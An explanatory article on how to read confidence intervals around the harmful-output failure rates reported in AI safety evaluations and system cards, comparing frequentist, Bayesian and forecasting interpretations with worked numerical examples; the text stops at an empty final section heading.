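# Interpreting confidence intervals on the failure rate of an evaluated AI system

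## Failure rates and the intervals drawn around them

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that a trial, such as one response to one prompt, ends in an output judged harmful. Testers can't read this probability directly from the system, so they estimate it by running the system on a sample of inputs and dividing the number of harmful outputs by the number of trials. Another sample would have given a somewhat different count, so they usually report a range beside the result, most often a 95 percent confidence interval. AI companies publish such figures in system cards, the reports on capability and safety that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets in a table of how often the model refused to help an attacker.

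A reader of such a table usually cares about the system people are about to use. How much the reported interval helps them judge that system depends on how the testers ran the test and exactly what they tested.

### How a harmful-output test runs

A test's result depends on the pool of prompts it draws from. OpenAI builds one of its main test sets from difficult conversations in real use, focusing on cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Easier prompts eventually stop being informative. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 system card for *ChatGPT agent* that its recent models performed almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes.

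The system then answers each prompt. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it normally picks each token at random according to probabilities that it computes as it goes. The same model can therefore give a safe answer to a prompt one time and a harmful answer the next. Each prompt has some probability of getting a harmful answer, and testers have to estimate that probability by sampling responses. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that testers cannot in general calculate it exactly because the number of possible responses is the size of the vocabulary raised to the power of the response's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens, there are 10 to the power 500 possible responses.

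Next, a judge, either a person or another model, labels each response harmful or not under a scoring rule. In its difficult conversations, OpenAI counts a response as harmful if its safety policies disallow the response or the model's actions. In its tests with persistent attackers, OpenAI counts a response as harmful if it could meaningfully help with a harmful request. A response could fail one rule and pass the other, so a failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

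What remains is arithmetic. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026), a paper on making text generators safer, writes it out in a form that covers most such tests. Let $y_{i,s}$ equal 1 if the judge labels the response to prompt $i$ in run $s$ unsafe, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ prompts and $S$ runs, the unsafe rate in percent is

$$\hat r = \frac{100}{nS}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{s=1}^{S} y_{i,s}.$$

The paper's main tests use 600 prompts, each run three times, for a total of 1,800 labels. With only one response per prompt, the failure rate would be the number of failures divided by the number of prompts.

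Suppose testers draw 2,000 prompts at random from a large pool they have described, collect one response to each, and the judge labels 6 of the responses harmful. The observed rate is 6/2,000, or 0.30 percent. The exact 95 percent interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.65 percent. It is called exact because its formula uses the probabilities of the possible counts directly instead of a bell-curve approximation. The interval extends further above 0.30 percent than below it, as intervals for rare events generally do, because a rate cannot fall below zero.

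The quantity that this interval aims at has a definition of its own. If the pool holds $N$ prompts and $p(x)$ is the probability that a response to prompt $x$ gets the label "harmful", the failure rate over the pool is the average

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} p(x).$$

If a tester picks one prompt at random and samples one response to it, the chance of seeing a failure is exactly $p$. That chance is 0.3 percent whether 3 prompts in every 1,000 always fail and the rest never do, or every prompt fails 0.3 percent of the time, so the tester cannot use the count of 6 to distinguish the two cases.

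### Three things people call "the model"

The 6 failures came from the tested version of the system, which is a particular set of weights (the numbers that training produced) run with particular settings, instructions and whatever filters the testers left on. Changing any of these produces a different version, which may have a different failure rate.

People use the deployed system, which is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools and serving software at a given date. This system can differ greatly from the version that was tested. OpenAI ran its difficult conversations on GPT-6 Astra without the system-level safeguards used in its products, to check the model's underlying behavior. Anthropic ran its standard safety evaluations on Claude Mythos 5.1, but the publicly released version is Claude Fable 5.1. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system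 card, the two share the same underlying model, but Fable adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for misuse.

Sometimes the user's answer comes from a different model than the one named on the product. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's description of how this works in an earlier release, Claude Fable 5. When classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a new model on an existing model's outputs), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the response. A test that sent such requests straight to Fable 5's weights would have measured Fable 5's responses, although users would have received Opus 4.8's.

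Dates matter for the same reason. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the company had already documented under the same names in September. OpenAI also cautions that the scores its cards show for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores it published at launch.

The training recipe is more abstract. It consists of the data, procedure and settings a developer uses to train a model. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the data, so two runs of the same recipe generally produce different weights and possibly different failure rates. The claim that "models trained this way fail about 0.3 percent of the time" is about the recipe. The example includes 2,000 prompts but only one training run, which is too few to estimate how much the failure rate varies between runs.

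### Coverage and the hundred teams

The idea behind the interval comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1937 paper *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability*. Statisticians already wrote an estimate plus or minus some measure of its error. Neyman took this to mean that they really wanted two numbers, a lower and an upper limit between which the true value presumably lies, and asked how to choose the limits so that probability theory justified the practice.

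His answer treats the true value as a fixed, unknown constant and the limits as random, because the limits depend on which sample the experiment happens to produce. Write $p$ for the true failure rate, $E$ for the sample, and $L(E)$ and $U(E)$ for the limits computed from it. A method for computing limits gives 95 percent confidence intervals if

$$P\{\,L(E)\le p\le U(E)\,\} = 0.95 \quad\text{whatever the value of } p.$$

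The last clause matters because the tester does not know $p$, and a method that worked at 0.3 percent but broke down at 0.05 percent would be of little use. The tester draws a sample, computes the two limits and states that the true value lies between them. Neyman argued that over a long series of such statements, about 95 in 100 will be correct. The statements may even concern quite different problems, provided that each interval comes from a method with the same 95 percent property. A method's coverage is the share of repeated samples in which its interval contains the true value.

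The running numbers show this at work. Suppose that the true failure rate of the tested version on the pool is exactly 0.3 percent, and that a hundred teams, none of whom know this, repeat the test. Each team draws 2,000 fresh prompts from the pool, collects one response to each, hands the responses to the same judge and computes the exact 95 percent interval from its own count. The average count is 6, but only about 16 of the teams will find exactly 6. The others find more or fewer, and their intervals move accordingly:

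| Failures in 2,000 | Observed rate (%) | Exact 95% interval (%) | Contains 0.3%? | Expected teams out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.28 | no | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.36 | yes | 4.4 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.65 | yes | 16.1 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.27 to 0.98 | yes | 2.2 |
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.31 to 1.05 | no | 1.1 |

Any team that finds from 2 to 11 failures gets an interval that contains the true rate of 0.3 percent. About 2 of the hundred teams find 0 or 1 failures, and their intervals lie entirely below the true rate. About 2 more find 12 or more failures and get intervals entirely above it. The other 96 or so teams get intervals that contain the true rate, though in any actual hundred the number might be 94 or 98.

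The expected figure is 96 instead of 95 because failures come in whole numbers. If the intervals were slightly narrower, so that a count of 11 also produced one that missed the true rate, coverage at this rate would drop to about 94 percent. The exact method is designed to give at least 95 percent coverage at every true rate, so it usually gives slightly more.

All hundred teams test the same version of the system with the same pool, judge and settings. They differ only in their samples, meaning the prompts each team drew and the responses the system happened to produce. If half the teams had received next month's update, their intervals would have estimated a different failure rate. Changing the settings has the same effect. For example, a model has a separate harmfulness probability at each temperature, the setting that controls how readily it picks less likely tokens. *Sound Probabilistic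 Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* computes separate intervals for one model and one prompt at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

Testers usually have only one sample, so they have to estimate how much the failure rate would vary across other samples. A common method is to reuse the sample they have. *The Tokens Strike Back* draws prompts at random from those already tested, allowing repeats, recomputes the rate, and does this 5,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results forms the interval. The paper also reports the range of its results across runs, which it states is not a confidence interval.

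*Membrane* (2026), which tests a defense for AI agents, makes the same distinction. Its intervals come from a single pass over a fixed set of test items, including 320 harmful prompts from the public benchmark HarmBench, and describe only sampling uncertainty. The paper does not pool its three runs into one larger sample, because the later runs reuse the same items and so are not independent draws. Similarly, running the 2,000 prompts in the example three times would not amount to testing 6,000 prompts.

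### Other kinds of interval

Credible intervals and prediction intervals look the same on the page as confidence intervals but mean different things. A confidence interval is made by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. A credible interval contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and a prior, which describes what was plausible before the data came in. Neyman's method for confidence intervals needs no prior, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Neyman method of confidence intervals* counts as its advantage over the Bayesian approach, which produces credible intervals. A prediction interval is meant to contain a future result, such as the failure rate of the next model trained from the same recipe.

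Engineers and laboratory scientists may use a fourth term, "coverage interval". The standard dictionary of measurement science, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, is maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). It defines a coverage interval as a range containing the set of true values of the measured quantity "with a stated probability, based on the information available". A note to the entry warns against calling this a confidence interval, to avoid confusion with the statistical concept. The term seems likely to remain in use, since the draft fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), which went out for a vote in April 2026, still has an entry for it.

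A coverage interval is closer in form to a credible interval than to Neyman's confidence interval, because its probability applies to the particular range reported and depends on what the measurer knows. The neighboring entry, JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.37 coverage probability*, defines the term as the probability that a specified interval contains the true values, and adds that the committee's own guide to measurement uncertainty also calls it "level of confidence". These terms are easy to confuse with the statistical ones, since a statistician who reports 95 percent coverage is describing how a method performs over many samples, while a metrologist who reports a 95 percent coverage probability is describing one interval.

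## What 95 percent says about the one system tested

Someone deciding whether to use the system in the running example usually has only one report, and would like to conclude from it that "there is a 95 percent chance that this system's failure rate lies between 0.11 and 0.65 percent." Statisticians have argued over such statements since Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) quotes an early skeptic, the statistician Arthur Bowley, who suspected that the "confidence" might be a "confidence trick". Bowley wanted to know the chance that the true value lay within the limits. He thought nobody could work this out without first judging how likely the possible values were, which Neyman's method does not do.

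### Neyman: the 95 percent belongs to the method

Neyman agreed that his method did not supply the chance Bowley wanted. In 1937 he asked whether there is a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between the limits once the sample has been drawn and the limits calculated. "The answer is obviously in the negative," he wrote. After the test, the failure rate and both limits are fixed numbers, so the interval from 0.11 to 0.65 percent either contains the failure rate or does not, and nothing random is left to assign a probability to.

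The hundred teams in the earlier example show why he insisted on this. A team that saw only 1 failure was as justified as the others in calling its interval a 95 percent interval, but the interval missed the true rate, and the team could not have discovered this from its own data.

Neyman advised acting on the interval anyway. In a 1941 passage that Morey and colleagues quote, he wrote that the user of an interval decides "to behave as if we actually knew" that it contains the true value, and that this decision involves no belief about the value. This sounds odd as advice about one system, but it makes more sense for someone who reads many reports.

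Suppose a regulator reads independent reports on 200 systems, each with a 95 percent interval from a sound test, and treats every interval as correct. About 10 of the intervals will miss the true failure rate, though the number could easily be 5 or 15. The exact method allows at most a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side, so up to about 5 of the systems will have failure rates above their reported upper limits. The regulator can plan for that many but can't tell which intervals are wrong, because they look like the rest.

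The guarantee also applies to the 200 intervals together, and it can fail badly for a few chosen because of their results. Suppose all 200 systems fail at a true rate of 0.3 percent and testers run each on 2,000 prompts. A buyer chooses the system with the fewest failures. There is about a 97 percent chance that this system had 0 or 1 failures in its test, and either count gives an interval entirely below 0.3 percent. So the buyer will almost always rely on an interval that misses the true rate, even though we can expect at least 95 percent of the 200 intervals to contain it.

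### The Bayesian answer: the sentence needs a prior

Bayesians also treat the failure rate as a fixed number, but they use probability to describe what somebody knows about it. They can therefore meaningfully say that the rate has a 95 percent chance of lying in a particular interval. The test result alone does not determine that chance. An analyst has to start from a prior and combine it with the likelihood, which measures how well each possible failure rate accounts for the data.

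For a failure rate $p$, the likelihood of 6 failures and 1,994 safe responses is proportional to $p^{6}(1-p)^{1994}$. Analysts often choose a prior from the beta family, written Beta$(a,b)$, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Multiplying the two expressions gives another beta distribution, so the updating is simple addition:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\,b)\;\longrightarrow\;\text{Beta}(a+6,\;b+1994).$$

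Under a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. After the test, the prior becomes Beta(7, 1995), whose middle 95 percent runs from about 0.14 to 0.65 percent.

Another analyst might know that the developer's earlier releases failed less often than this, and start from Beta(1, 2000). This prior has an average of 0.05 percent and puts 95 percent of its probability on rates below 0.15 percent. It is equivalent to starting from the uniform prior and then seeing 1,999 trials without a failure. After the same 6 failures in 2,000, the analyst's 95 percent credible interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.33 percent.

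The sentence itself can now be checked against each prior, by calculating how much of the updated probability lies between 0.11 and 0.65 percent:

| Prior | 95% credible interval (%) | Chance that the rate is between 0.11% and 0.65% | Chance that the rate is above 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.14 to 0.65 | 97% | 13% |
| Record of safer releases, Beta(1, 2000) | 0.07 to 0.33 | 84% | 0.03% |

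Using the same 6 failures, the analyst with the uniform prior could say "97 percent" and the one with the favorable record could say "84 percent".

Morey and colleagues conclude from arguments like this that scientists should not interpret a confidence interval unless some other theory justifies an interpretation. That seems too strict here, where the uniform prior gives nearly the same interval as Neyman's method. Perezgonzalez (2017), commenting on their paper, suggests that the distinction may not matter in practice when people start from uninformative priors. The uniform prior is still an odd description of ignorance, since it assigns a 99 percent probability to failure rates above 1 percent, which hardly anyone would expect of a released system on ordinary prompts. With 2,000 trials, though, the data mostly outweigh the prior.

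Whether the choice matters to a decision depends on the decision's threshold. If a hospital will accept any system that fails less than 1 percent of the time, the choice makes no difference, because the confidence interval and both credible intervals lie below 1 percent. It also makes no difference if the hospital requires a failure rate below 0.05 percent, because all three intervals lie above that.

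If the threshold is 0.5 percent instead, the confidence interval includes it, so the test has not ruled out an unacceptable rate. With the uniform prior, the chance that the system is over the threshold is 13 percent. With the Beta(1, 2000) prior based on the favorable record, it is about 1 in 4,000. If the hospital approves the system because of the last figure, it is relying largely on the earlier releases, and it should ask how closely they resemble the new one. The test gives some reason to doubt that they do. Under the Beta(1, 2000) prior, the expected number of failures in 2,000 trials is about 1, and the chance of 6 or more is under 2 percent.

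More testing brings the intervals from the two priors closer together. If testers ran 20,000 prompts and found 60 failures, the uniform prior would give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.39 percent and the favorable prior about 0.21 to 0.35 percent.

### 95 percent as a forecast when nothing else is known

One can defend the original sentence without a prior. R. A. Fisher, a contemporary and critic of Neyman, tried something similar with his "fiducial" argument. In a 1956 passage quoted in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*, Fisher begins with a quantity of which "nothing is known" and uses the observations to give it a probability distribution. A more recent version keeps Neyman's method unchanged and is based on what someone should say if they had to bet on whether one interval was right.

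Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, treats this as a forecasting problem. The event is "this interval contains the true value", and the forecaster must name a probability $q$ for it. A proper scoring rule is a system of penalties under which forecasters do best on average by stating the true probability. One such rule charges the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a correct interval as 1 and a miss as 0. If 95 percent of intervals are correct, the average penalty is

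$$0.95\,(1-q)^2+0.05\,q^2,$$

which is lowest at $q=0.95$, where it equals 0.0475. Always declaring that the interval is right means forecasting $q=1$, which costs 0.05. A forecaster who shrugs and says 50 percent pays 0.25. So Lee recommends 95 percent as the forecast for a single interval, even after the data are in, unless some feature of the data gives a reason to change it.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, reach a similar position by comparing an interval to a raffle ticket. Someone holding one of 1,000 tickets will say they have a 0.001 probability of holding the winning number until the organizers announce the winner. An interval is like a ticket with a 0.95 probability of winning in a raffle whose draw never takes place, since nobody ever learns the true value. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana agree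 with Neyman that no probability attaches to the particular interval. They attach it to the claim "the true value lies between these limits", which they regard as a random draw from a population of claims, 95 percent of which are true.

Medicine seems to offer a precedent for using a probability about a fact that is already settled. Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, imagines a patient who has tested positive for flu. The test detects 75 percent of real cases and comes back negative for 98 percent of people without flu, and 10 percent of people like this patient have it. The chance that the patient has flu is then 81 percent. The patient either has flu or doesn't, but any sensible doctor would still use the 81 percent.

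This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a settled fact can never have a probability. It is less helpful to someone who wants to avoid priors, because the 10 percent prevalence serves as a prior. If only 1 percent of such patients had flu, the same positive result would mean a 27 percent chance of flu. For AI systems, the prior would be how common each failure rate is among the systems people test, which is much harder to look up than the prevalence of flu.

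The 95 percent forecast also depends on the forecaster having no further useful information. *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021) explains this condition in terms of betting. If a person treats 95 percent as the fair price of a bet on the interval, an opponent could win money in the long run by finding a "relevant subset", an identifiable group of samples in which the method is right more or less than 95 percent of the time, and betting selectively. The paper proves that no such subset exists when the confidence comes from the full likelihood, which roughly means that it uses all the information in the data.

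Morey and colleagues use the example of a lost submarine to show what can go wrong otherwise. The submarine is 10 meters long, with a rescue hatch in the middle, and two bubbles rise from independent random points along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to come up on either side of the hatch, so half the time they come up on opposite sides. The stretch between the bubbles is therefore a valid 50 percent confidence interval for the hatch's position.

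If the bubbles appear 9 meters apart, they must have come from near the two ends, so the hatch is certainly between them. A rescuer who claimed only 50 percent confidence would be ignoring visible evidence. If the bubbles appear half a meter apart, the interval contains the hatch only about 5 percent of the time. The interval contains the hatch in half of all samples, but the rescuers can learn far more about their own sample from the distance between the bubbles.

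A count of failures contains no obvious clue like the distance between the bubbles. But every test in which 2,000 prompts produce exactly 6 failures yields the same interval, 0.11 to 0.65 percent. All of those intervals would be correct if every system that people tested had a true rate of 0.3 percent, and all would be wrong if every system had a true rate of 0.05 percent, though counts of 6 would then be rare. The share that are correct therefore depends on the mix of systems that people test, which is what a prior is supposed to represent.

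The forecast is therefore most convincing to someone who knows only that a sound method produced the interval and has not yet seen its limits. Most readers of an evaluation also have some idea of how often comparable systems fail. If the interval is far from those rates, they should be less than 95 percent confident that it contains the true failure rate.

### How people read confidence intervals

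Many people use the sentence without having any of these arguments in mind. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues (2014), in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, gave a short questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at three Dutch universities. The first-years had not yet taken a course in statistical inference. The questionnaire described a professor who reports a 95 percent confidence interval for a mean of 0.1 to 0.4, and it asked whether each of six statements followed from this. Hoekstra and colleagues regarded all six as false. The percentages of people who marked each one true, after the removal of two incomplete or unclear forms, were as follows:

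| Statement (paraphrased) | First-years | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| The true mean equals 0 with less than 5% probability | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| The hypothesis that the true mean is 0 is likely to be wrong | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| The true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
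| In repeated experiments, the true mean would be between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of them | 66 | 79 | 58 |

Researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements on average, and the untrained first-years accepted 3.51. Only 3 percent of the researchers rejected all six. People who rated their statistical experience more highly did no better.

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, objected that some of the statements are correct under other common meanings of "probability", which the participants may have had in mind. One of the rewordings they offered to show this amounts to "if the sample is among the 95 percent in which the estimate falls close enough to the true mean, the true mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4".

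Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that "close enough" here just means close enough for the interval to contain the true mean. The rewording is true, but it only repeats the definition of a confidence interval and doesn't help the reader locate the mean.

They also re-examined the answers. Someone who understood intervals as Miller and Ulrich proposed should have accepted the first five statements and rejected the one about repeated experiments. Only 7 of the 151 participants beyond their first year did so. Of those who gave a 95 percent probability to the range from 0.1 to 0.4, only 51 percent also accepted that the mean was above 0 with at least 95 percent probability, which must be true because the whole range is above 0. Such answers are hard to explain as a different but consistent view of probability.

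However, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana criticized the survey for including no correct statement and no "I don't know" option, so that guesses counted as misunderstandings. They repeated it with students and added two statements that they considered correct. First-years accepted the correct and incorrect statements about equally often. Master's students favored the correct ones, more strongly once the researchers set aside answers that the students would rather have left blank. But one of the added statements assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true mean lying between 0.1 and 0.4. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reject that statement for the reason Neyman gave.

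So the proportion who accepted the 95 percent probability is an unreliable measure of confusion, since a few statisticians would defend a version of that statement. The statement about repeated experiments is better evidence, because it describes a true mean that changes between experiments, which everyone agrees is wrong. 58 percent of the researchers accepted it. Later surveys found similar misunderstandings. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed about 12 studies of confidence intervals with more than 5,700 participants, including clinicians and researchers, and found that experience did not reliably help. Readers of AI evaluations may interpret intervals better than psychologists and doctors do, but it would be unwise to assume so.

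### Failures per day

A small failure rate can still mean many failures. If a deployed system gives a million responses a day, and these resemble the responses in the test, the interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent corresponds to between 1,100 and 6,500 expected failures a day. The observed rate of 0.30 percent corresponds to 3,000. The analyst with the favorable record would expect 700 to 3,300. Close resemblance to the test is hard to achieve, because users may send different requests or use a different version of the system.

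The range of 1,100 to 6,500 failures a day describes uncertainty about a single underlying rate, which the testers don't know, rather than how much the count will vary from day to day. If that rate is 0.3 percent and failures occur independently, about 95 percent of days will bring between 2,890 and 3,110 failures. If it is 0.6 percent, the daily count will usually be between 5,850 and 6,150. An operator who sees 2,000 failures on Monday and 5,000 on Tuesday should therefore investigate, even though both counts are inside the converted interval, because something about the system or its users has probably changed.

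A small service's observed daily failure rate can often fall outside the interval from the test, even when nothing is wrong with the test or the system. With 200 responses a day and a true failure rate of 0.3 percent, the service will see no failures on about 55 percent of days, one failure (a rate of 0.5 percent) on about 33 percent, and two or more (1 percent or higher) on the rest. The observed rate will fall outside the interval on about two days in three.

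In simulations, about 83.4 percent of future sample means fall inside the first study's 95 percent interval. Lytsy and colleagues describe surveys by Cumming and colleagues in which researchers tended to put the proportion at about 95 percent. The proportion is lower because both studies have sampling error. For two large samples of equal size, the difference between the results has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single result. An interval that reaches 1.96 standard deviations either side of the first result therefore reaches only $1.96/\sqrt{2}\approx 1.39$ standard deviations of the difference, and a normal distribution has 83.4 percent of its probability within that distance of its mean. Someone who wants a range for the next test result needs a prediction interval, which is wider.

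### The risk of a particular user or request

The failure rate is an average over the pool of prompts, so it can be a poor guide to any one of them. Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. An individual case belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies alone don't determine which one applies to the individual. Morey and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example adapted from the nineteenth-century logician John Venn, which considers the probability that Jane, an African-American woman, will die of cancer. The rates among women, among African-Americans and among African-American women are all possible answers. Adding details such as her profession and city narrows the group further. The narrowest group contains only Jane, and its rate is either 0 or 100 percent.

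The example shows why Neyman would not attach 95 percent to a single interval, because that interval also belongs to many other groups, such as wide intervals or narrow ones. The same example applies just as well to someone who types a question into the tested system and wonders how likely the answer is to be harmful.

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 prompts in the example were about medicines and produced 4 of the 6 failures. Their observed failure rate would be 4 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of about 1.1 to 9.9 percent, compared with an observed rate of about 0.1 percent for the other 1,900. The overall rate of 0.30 percent would greatly understate the risk for a patient asking about a dose and overstate it for a programmer asking about a spreadsheet. Questions about medicines could be divided further, by drug or by language, but each group would soon contain too few of the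 2,000 prompts to give a useful estimate.

A user's risk also depends on how much they use the system. If every request had the same independent 0.3 percent chance of a harmful answer, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have about a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one. If all the failures came from a few kinds of prompt that this person never sends, the chance would be zero.

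## Identifying which rate the interval describes

Before applying an interval to any user, a reader has to know which failure rate it is meant to contain. Statisticians call this rate the estimand. To identify it, the reader needs to know what the testers counted, which prompts they used, which settings the system ran under, and which rule the judge applied.

A change in any of these can change the result while the system stays the same. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against treating a harm rate as a property of the model alone, because the observed rate also depends on how testers try to provoke harm, how they sample and how they score. Settings are the easiest of the four to handle, since they are part of what defines the tested version. The other three involve choices that authors often leave unstated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026),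 in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed studies that report how often attacks on AI systems succeed and found that the definitions of "success rate" were often ambiguous.

### These prompts or prompts like them

A failure rate of 0.30 percent could describe the 2,000 prompts in the test or a larger population of prompts like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), distinguishes these two quantities for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. "Benchmark accuracy" is a system's performance on the fixed questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all the potential questions similar to them. The same distinction applies to failure rates, which measure harmful responses instead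 of correct answers.

Whether to estimate the failure rate on the fixed questions or in the wider population depends on how the result will be used. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, recommends the rate on the fixed questions for comparing two models on the same problems or for auditing a set that matters in itself. Someone repeating such an evaluation would use the same questions, so differences between questions are not a source of sampling error. A hospital choosing a system cares more about the rate in the wider population than about the rate on the 2,000 prompts.

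The wider target usually needs a wider interval because chance enters twice: in which prompts the testers happen to draw, and in which responses the system happens to give. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score into these two parts. Suppose testers draw $n$ prompts and collect $R$ responses to each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the failure probability $p(x)$ from prompt to prompt, and let $w$ be the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, which measures the randomness of a single response. The variance of the observed rate is then

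$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{w}{R}\right)\ \text{for the population,}\qquad \frac{w}{nR}\ \text{for the fixed prompts.}$$

Collecting more responses per prompt shrinks only the terms containing $w$. The uncertainty from $\sigma_b^2$ remains until the testers draw more prompts.

Suppose the testers in the running example collect five responses to each of their 2,000 prompts and find 30 harmful responses among the 10,000. It is tempting to treat these as 10,000 independent trials, which gives an exact 95 percent interval of about 0.20 to 0.43 percent. Whether that is right depends on how the failures are spread over the prompts:

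| True behavior of the system | Rate for these 2,000 prompts (%) | 95% interval for the pool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of the prompts always fail, the others never do | 0.30, with no sampling error | 0.11 to 0.65 |
| Every prompt fails 0.3% of the time | 0.30, already known exactly if every probability is known; estimated as 0.20 to 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.43 |

In the first row, the pooled interval of 0.20 to 0.43 percent is too narrow for the failure rate on the pool and too wide for the rate on the 2,000 prompts. Repeating the same 6 bad prompts five times added no information about how common bad prompts are in the pool. In the second row, the pooled interval suits both rates because all prompts behave alike.

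Real tests can come close to the first row. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two instructions. On average, all five runs had the same result, either solved or failed, in about 80 percent of cases. For the typical model, the interval from pooling every run was about half the correct width for the rate on new problems and about twice the correct width for the rate on the fixed 99.

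Keller and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, so two models could differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population of questions. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, gave valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

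The report's main proposal is a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is along with how able each system is. In a simple version, the probability $p_{ij}$ that system $i$ answers question $j$ correctly follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j,\qquad d_j\sim \text{Normal}(0,\tau^2),$$

where $a_i$ is the system's ability and $d_j$ the question's difficulty. The analyst estimates the abilities and the spread of difficulties, $\tau$, from all the results together, then averages over that spread to predict performance on new questions. On GPQA-Diamond this gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy. The gain depends on extra assumptions, such as the bell-shaped distribution of difficulty in this version, though analysts can check some of them against the data.

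The statistical model also separates inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. Some of the tested models averaged about 83 percent on two reasoning tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are valid. Their answers to any one question were more consistent on the table task than on the argument task, but their performance varied more between questions. A score on the table task therefore depends more on which questions the test includes, and its two intervals should differ more.

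The running example has only one response per prompt from one system, so a mixed model can't separate the two kinds of variation without repeated responses or other systems' results on the same prompts. The exact interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent describes the failure rate for the pool without this separation, because the testers drew the prompts at random. The interval may be much wider than necessary for the failure rate on the 2,000 prompts alone.

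### Prompts written by hand

Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. The running example uses a random draw from an actual pool. In many tests, though, staff write the prompts or collect them from convenient sources, so the prompts are not a random sample of any larger population.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own test. They took the most recent public problems from a programming website, so the closest population they could define was the problems released in that period, and they had used essentially all of those. They call it an idealization to treat the problems as a sample from a wider population, and they also report intervals for the fixed set of problems.

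Handwritten prompts can also fail to represent the population their writers intended. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had designed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which a system could provide without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. Of the 10 prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering 1 would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering 2 clearly would not, and the other 7 were borderline. A high rate of answering these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a system often helps with forbidden requests.

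Writing more prompts narrows the interval but does not correct for the kinds of request a team leaves out. In the earlier example, questions about medicines made up 100 of the 2,000 prompts and produced 4 of the 6 failures. A team that wrote its own prompts and never thought of medicines would see a failure rate of about 0.1 percent. If it wrote 20,000 such prompts and found 20 failures, its interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.15 percent, entirely below the 0.30 percent observed on the random sample. The interval would still be reasonable for the team's own prompts, since the system's responses to them are random. Applying it to other prompts would require an argument that the team had covered the important kinds of request in roughly the right proportions.

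### Responses, prompts and repeated tries

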